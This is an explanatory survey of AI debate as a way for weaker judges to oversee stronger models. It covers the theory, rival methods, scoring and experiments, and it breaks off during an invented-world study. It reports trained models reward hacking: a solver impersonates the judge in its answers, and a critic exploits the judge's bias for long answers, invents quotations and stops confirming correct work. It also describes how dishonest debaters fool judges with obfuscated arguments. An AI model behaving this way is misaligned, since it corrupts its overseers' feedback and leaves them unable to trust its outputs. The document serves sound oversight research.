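# Testing AI debate on questions whose answers are hidden or not yet known

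## Debate, its rivals and the missing win condition

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, the attempt to give a strong system accurate feedback from a weaker overseer. Developers already train language models on people's approval of their answers, but approval stops being a useful guide when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

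### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to let a false statement pass. During training, the agents play this game against each other many times. Afterwards, an agent can answer without debating, because the game should already have shaped what it says.

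The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact they had not considered, and the exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one path that two strong opponents chose through the tree of possible arguments.

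The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honest argument wins when both sides play their best, and training should push both agents towards honesty. The claim has a mathematical counterpart, in which a fast algorithm stands in for the human judge. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below about a million. The judge can test one number for primality but has no time to test them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half again. After twenty halvings she is making a claim about a single number, which the judge checks. Through debates of this kind, a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time)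 checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play at turn-limited Go. The same judge checking a single agent's answers can settle only problems in NP, a class most theorists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always gets the last small step right.

They tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and then they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge. The judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%.

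### Winning and being right

Board games gave the proposal much of its appeal. AlphaZero is a program that plays Go, chess and shogi far better than people do, so a beginner cannot tell whether one of its moves is good. But if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, the beginner only has to count the score in Go or recognize checkmate in chess to know who won. Applying the rules takes no effort and identifies the winner without error, and a program can train on the results for as long as its makers like.

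Debate has no such rule, so the judge's verdict decides who won, and that verdict can be wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this gap formally. It defines "debate error" as the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and this distance is not part of the debaters' payoffs. In a Go match, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate, but a compelling lie may win a debate over which of two immigration policies does more good.

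Even with perfect play, an honest debater can fail to convince the judge of a true statement. For example, a statement might be true only if ten separate facts all hold, while each debater gets only nine turns. The honest debater cannot show all ten facts, and the liar talks about something else, so the judge still doubts the statement when the turns run out.

Human judges add errors of their own. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding or needless jargon. The team assigned these tricks equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and to its opponent. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The team had kept only tricks that had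 already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

In training, a few bad verdicts can do disproportionate harm. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved that for some problems, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with an infallible judge, but *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows with *d* times *k*. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* bad labels cause little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. The debate result is a worst case, and typical problems may be less sensitive to bad verdicts. The researchers also point out that training may never find a winning honest strategy even when one exists.

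Counting debate wins therefore cannot show that debate works. A test needs the right answer from outside the protocol, which Liu and colleagues had because each mystery came with a solution.

### What debate has to beat

When the right answer is known, researchers can also check whether a simpler procedure would have reached it as often as debate. The simplest is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat it as a baseline that any form of assistance should improve on. The baseline matters because judges bring their own knowledge and prejudice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Their human judges scored only 57.6%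 after the debate, but that was up from 41.3% before it.

Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. One AI argues unopposed for one answer, and in most versions the judge may ask questions. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in the judge's position. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy the consultant picks its own answer, and if it picks correctly four times in five, the same judge scores 80%. Beating consultancy with assigned answers may therefore be weak evidence that debate would beat open consultancy.

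A single critique is a rival to multi-round debate that takes less computation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a critic agree or disagree with it before a weaker judge ruled. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique kept most of the benefit. Anyone who recommends several rounds of debate has to show that the later rounds help enough to justify the extra computation.

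Two more rivals do without a judge. In independent voting, several models answer separately and the majority wins. In deliberation, they share their reasoning and revise their answers, with no opposing roles. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, for instance, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three models forecast an event, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again, then took the median. Much of the literature calls this "multi-agent debate", which can be confusing because the models don't have to defend a side and no judge rules on the result.

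Theorists disagree about whether such exchanges add anything to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent's belief in the correct answer as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Reading a peer's answer can raise or lower that belief but doesn't change it on average, and the majority vote accounts for most of the gain. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses that result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that interaction can beat the vote under other assumptions. The martingale result requires a kind of symmetry, in which each agent's belief matches the average of its neighbours'. In judged debate, the participants have opposite roles and someone else makes the decision, so neither theorem applies directly.

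### Sandwiching

Questions that are too hard for the overseer may also be too hard for the experimenters, which makes any of these methods awkward to test. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed sandwiching to get around this. Researchers choose a task on which a model outperforms one group of people but falls short of another. The weaker group works with the model, by debate or any other method, and tries to match what the stronger group would have said.

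Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) spelled out the roles in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using medical advice as an example. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from a model without consulting a clinician or a medical text. Clinicians only score the result at the end, because overseers of a future system will have no such experts to ask. The trial by Bowman and colleagues used exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to consult, with ready-made answer keys in place of experts. They had to discard one participant in five on each task. On the exam questions, the discarded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four, and so was no longer the weaker party.

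Questions about stories have since become a standard way to simulate a gap in expertise. In Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the expert has read the story and the non-expert judge has not. This setup is easy to repeat, but lacking a text is different from lacking the ability to follow an argument.

Sandwiching no longer works when no person outperforms the model. Cotra raised this case herself, with stock-picking as the example, and guessed that techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments would probably keep working. But stock-picking can also be tested without a better human expert, because the answer, though unknown today, can be looked up in a year.

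### Hidden truth and delayed truth

A hidden ground truth is a correct answer that the experimenters know but keep from the judge. Sometimes the debaters know the answer or hold the evidence for it, as in the digit experiment. Sometimes the experimenters keep the answer from the debaters too, as in the logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, where a solution counts as correct only if it matches a target grid that the models never see. A delayed ground truth is an answer that nobody has when the argument takes place.

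| While the debate runs | Debaters | Experimenters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth hidden from the judge alone | know it or hold the evidence | know it | a digit that only the debaters see |
| Truth hidden from judge and debaters | do not know it | know it | a puzzle whose solution stays locked away |
| Delayed truth | do not know it | do not know it | next year's share price |

If the debaters know the answer, one of them is lying, and the experiment measures whether the honest one wins. If nobody knows the answer yet, both may argue in good faith, so the experiment instead measures whether their argument brings the judge's view closer to what later happens.

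For delayed truth, the sound procedure is to ask, wait and score, but this can take months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Researchers who don't want to wait run a backtest instead, picking events that have already happened and restricting the forecaster to what people knew beforehand. The outcome is already recorded in newspapers and databases, and somebody has to keep the model from seeing it, so a backtest involves hidden truth even though it looks like delayed truth.

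### Leakage, cost and generalization

Leakage is any way the answer reaches a participant other than through the reasoning under test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given that question in a 2025 backtest can answer it without knowing anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer is no.

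Testing a method can take money, expert time, computation and waiting. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for a single verdict, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct one. The 400 completed submissions cost $1,800 before bonuses, and 369 remained after screening. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public summary of the proposal, Amodei and Irving warned that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, and might lose out to less safe methods that need less computation.

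A result on one set of questions generalizes if it also holds for others, most importantly the open problems that motivate these tests. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but got mixed results when the debaters and judge had the same information.

### Scoring a probability

When a judge only picks an answer, researchers count the correct picks. When a judge or forecaster states a probability, researchers need a finer measure, and the two standard ones are the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Researchers average either score over many questions, and lower is better.

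If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a log loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If it does not, the Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the log loss is −ln(1 − 0.8) ≈ 1.61.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
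| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two scores diverge in the bottom row. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident error can ruin an otherwise good average, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1. Schneider and Schramm used log loss as their main measure and repeated the analysis with Brier scores, which are less sensitive to extreme probabilities.

The Brier score and log loss both reward forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event's real chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest at *p* = *q*, as is expected log loss. On events with a real chance of 0.8, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.16, so a raw score is hard to interpret unless a rival has answered the same questions.

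The incentive weakens when many questions depend on one event and only the top of the ranking counts. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks each side has an even chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, but picks one winner and answers every question about American politics in 2025 as if that result were certain. Half the time, the forecaster gets an excellent score and beats a well-calibrated rival.

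## Experiments in which the answer is known but kept from the judge

Most experiments on debate use questions that somebody has already answered, and researchers count how often the judge's verdict matches the answer key. The experiments differ in what advantage the debaters have over the judge. The debaters may have a text that the judge cannot read, or they may be better at the task. The second advantage is more relevant to open problems, because they have no text to quote from. Researchers began with the first because it is easier to arrange.

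### Reading tests

The early tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with access to the whole story. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

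The writers in that test never replied to one another. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges got 74.8% of questions right with the story and quotations alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

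In both tests, only a time limit kept judges from reading the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from judges except for verified quotations that debaters chose to show, which revealed 3.5% of it in an average debate. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. No separate group judged without help, but judges stated a probability before each debate, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

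Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. They generated 16 candidate arguments for each turn and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Both kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
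|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | people with brief access to the story | 72.2% | not tested | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | people | 84% | 74% | near 50% (opening estimates) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | people | 78% | 80% | near 50% (opening estimates) |
| Khan and colleagues | people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

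In a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, apparently because GPT-4 lied badly. When a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. Consultancy therefore got worse with more skilled arguers, while debate got better. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern among models. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Developers can measure persuasiveness without an answer key because it depends only on whom the judge picks, but they need a key to find out whether making debaters more persuasive makes the judge more accurate.

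Some of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY questions and also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On easier questions, judges scored 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Rebuttal added 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 points on the harder ones.

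These results transfer poorly to open problems, partly because a debater who has the story can settle most disputes by quoting it. Michael and colleagues also point out that their judges were trying to pick the answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so debaters sometimes argued about what the writer had in mind. The dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that would have beaten an honest opponent, which would have made debate look better than it is.

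Leakage is also a risk, because the stories are in the public domain and probably in the models' training data. A model judge might remember a story that only the debaters are supposed to know. The judges that Khan and colleagues used probably did not, since they scored 48% without help, about what guessing would give.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which debaters and judge had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strength served as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge.

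On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than without. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases, because both were weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. They conclude that debate gave such judges a small benefit or none. Even on the reading tasks, a judge did best when it got the article and answered alone.

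The researchers did not train any of these models to debate or judge debates. They suspect that standard training favours direct answering because it is full of questions followed by answers.

They also tested what happens when a model argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to real use, because nobody could assign the right answer to one side on an open problem. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges mostly went along with the consultant, including when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Debate may therefore be a useful check on a confident model even where it does little for average accuracy.

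### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to either a competitive programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A critic running on the same model then called the solution right or wrong and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

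The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which needs some explaining. For the solutions that are really correct, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge recognizes. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the incorrect solutions gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

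Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts under debate in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
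| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

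The debater's lead over the judge at solving problems does not explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others. The lead was almost the same in the first Qwen pairing (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pairing (8.7 points), yet debate helped only in the first of these two. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that does not explain the difference either.

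The results follow the gap between the critic's and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this gap by subtracting the judge's score, when it saw only the problem and the solution, from the critic's score. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairings where debate helped. It was slightly behind the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and led by only 0.7 points in the weaker Qwen pairing, so it had little to offer the judge in either.

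The judge must also test what the critic tells it. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarize the critic's objections. The gap and the checking failed in the same two pairings, so one cannot tell from the data which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

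The gap also suggests why one critique gave almost all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who had read only the critic's opening already scored within three points of the critic itself, so rebuttals had little left to add. Verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. At least on code, the gain did not come from extra computation alone, because replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help as much in the Qwen pairing that benefited.

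Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the critic-judge gap on their own questions before relying on debate. Developers can't do this on an open problem, because the measurement requires an answer key, so they would have to measure the gap on solved problems and assume that it carries over. It may not, because errors in code and puzzles are unusually easy to demonstrate, while a flaw in a research argument may have no short proof. For example, one input that crashes a program proves the program faulty, and one example grid that breaks a proposed rule refutes the rule.

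### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The original proposal was to train models through debate, but most of these experiments only prompted them to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns from rewards set by the verdicts of another model, the judge. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

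A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. The judge was not trained during the experiment. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic who argued against the solution. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where the answer key set the rewards.

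Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate thus recovered about 45% of what the solver lost by learning from a fallible judge:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The modest two-point gain matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating other participants in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is important when the answers are unknown, because nobody can then see accuracy falling and stop training in time.

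The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge was biased towards long answers, so in early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They believe that without some such restriction, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. But a word limit also keeps an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even within the limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it largely stopped doing so because it received more reward when the solver lost.

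The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training. Later rounds may be worth adding only when the judge is easy to fool.

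In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the frozen judge of the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when it acted as the judge. This bears directly on open problems, because it shows that a debater can know the truth and still be unable to convince the judge of it.

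It is not yet clear how general the main result is. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026), in similar work on easier mathematics problems, found that accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse, with critics winning on spurious objections. The judge in the Kenton experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. A person judging a debate about an unsolved research question may be much less able to work out the answer alone.

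### Obfuscated arguments

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both understood the physics better than the judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

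The early debates did not work well, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points. The team responded with a recursive format in which the debaters pick one disputed claim, spend the next round on that claim alone, and repeat this until the point is small enough for the judge to decide. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording, so the team let their opponents cross-examine them about what they had meant. These changes left one problem unsolved.

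*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a flaw somewhere, but neither debater knows where. In their recipe for making one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then supports that claim with further claims chosen in the same way. After enough steps, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but the debater did not choose which ones and so cannot give them away.

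RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater can show that it is not prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can reply only that at least one of these claims must be false, because knowing which one would go a long way towards factoring the number.

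A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long honest argument, leaving the judge no good way to tell the two cases apart. Checking a step at random seldom helps, because nearly every step in the dishonest argument is sound. Confidence in each step is not enough either, since a judge who is 99% sure of each of thirty independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them hold (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool anyone in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. But they believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones.

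The physics debaters knew the right answer, so knowing the answer does not protect an honest debater. Being able to check each of the opponent's claims does help. In a reading test, the debater has the story and can check any claim against it and refute a false one with a quotation. Programs and grid puzzles allow similar checks. The debates are also too short for a sprawling argument. Khan and colleagues capped theirs at 900 words, and Kenton and colleagues allowed critics no more than 150. A dishonest debater therefore has little reason or room to obfuscate.

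The good results from such tests are therefore weak evidence that obfuscation is rare. Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, wrote in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Obfuscation seems most likely to appear in debates on research questions, because the arguments are long and often no one can check every step.

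### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply changes what the opponent has to do. In ordinary recursive debate, the honest side must find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, require the opponent only to estimate probabilities. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims that support it.
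2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That claim becomes the main claim of the next round, and the process repeats.

In each round, the judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with the estimate it gave a round earlier. If they differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover wins points from the estimator; otherwise, the prover loses the same number. A prover who said the estimate was about right neither gains nor loses points. The stakes more than double each round, so the latest round outweighs all the earlier ones combined. At the end, the judge rules directly on a claim small enough to assess.

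If the prover presents an obfuscated argument, the estimator can undermine the conclusion without finding the flaw, by giving the smaller claims low enough probabilities. To benefit, the prover must identify a wrong estimate and whether it is too high or too low, but the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover uses. The prover's guesses are then no better than chance, so it scores about zero on average by lying and can score more by telling the truth.

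This approach requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates cannot overturn its conclusion. Otherwise, when the estimator can win by expressing doubt, a dishonest one can overturn a true conclusion by slightly lowering every estimate. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent claims that are all certainly true. If the estimator puts each at 95%, the conclusion drops to 60% (0.95¹⁰), although no single estimate is far off.

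Independent evidence can make a conclusion's probability more stable. When a conclusion follows from any two of three independent findings, its probability is about 97% if each finding is 90% likely, and still about 94% if each is 85% likely. Lowering every estimate by five points lowers the conclusion's probability by three points here, compared with forty in the chain of ten.

If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The exception is when debaters get their stability by pooling evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. For example, three studies that share a faulty dataset would wrongly count as three separate findings.

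In the comments on the 2025 post, Elizabeth Barnes, who led the physics debates, praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the original examples. She noted that it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving added that the guarantee assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and ability. A stronger prover could hide things from a weaker estimator.

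A newer protocol improves the guarantees without covering more problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater breaks a claim into parts and states which parts are true. The opponent can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or pick a part to dispute. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the two-thirds said to support the claim will find a misdescribed paper at least a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3), and a few repetitions will probably expose the lie. But if the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and the opponent wins by pointing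 that out.

Honesty is the best strategy in this game whatever the other side does. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee held only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can query that judgment but uses no other information about it. Debate theory is therefore more useful for open questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as whether a treatment works, than for those that depend on one long chain of reasoning.

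### How quickly these tests expire

Even a well-designed test of this kind may not stay useful for long. Elasky and colleagues chose ARC-AGI-2 after finding that most of the benchmarks they surveyed had unreliable answer keys or were already too easy. Their best debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same benchmark, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

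An experiment can measure how well a critic catches mistakes only if the proposer makes some. On a set of 120 puzzles, a model that solves 62.5% leaves 45 wrong solutions for the critic to catch, while a model that solves 95.8% leaves about five. With only five wrong solutions, a single verdict changes the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

When a test becomes too easy for a model, researchers can handicap the model. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited their model to 768 tokens of reasoning, a few hundred words. But a handicapped model may not argue or make mistakes the way a stronger system would on a problem it finds hard. New questions avoid this problem, and researchers can produce many of them by inventing the facts too, as some have done in debates about fictional worlds.

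## Invented worlds and planted answers

An experimenter who makes up a continent, with its wars and tariffs, knows the answers to questions about it, but a model whose training ended before the continent was invented cannot have memorized them. This prevents the most familiar kind of leakage, but only while the material stays private, because later models may train on anything the experimenter puts online. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) therefore openly released only 11 of the 22 simulated worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*.

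The question itself can still give away the answer, since its wording may favour one side. The true answer may be more detailed than the false one, because the writer had facts to support it but had to invent a case for the other. Invented worlds borrow from the real one, so general knowledge may make one answer more plausible. If a language model wrote the questions, another model may share its tendencies, such as a tendency to favour answers in which hardship leads to progress.

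### Debates about three invented continents

In April 2026, an independent researcher used invented worlds to study whether a judge benefits from checking what debaters claim. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their states, political systems, histories and unresolved problems. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each of which was supposed to require several facts from the description and leave some real uncertainty. Every question came with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, plus a suggested line of argument for the wrong one. The debates ran as follows:

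1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, received the world description. One argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one.
2. Each debater made three statements, and chance decided who went first.
3. A judge without the description read the six statements. The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.
4. The judge could ask an oracle whether the description supported a particular assertion. The oracle, also a copy of the 70B model, could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".
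5. The judge chose a winner.

This setup resembles the earlier reading tests but uses an invented text instead of a story the models might know. The researcher generated three debates per question, 318 in all, and gave each judge the same transcripts with different limits on queries. The researcher tested a limit of twenty queries only with the larger judge, and only on 39 transcripts.

| Queries allowed | Dishonest side wins, larger judge | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge |
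|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |
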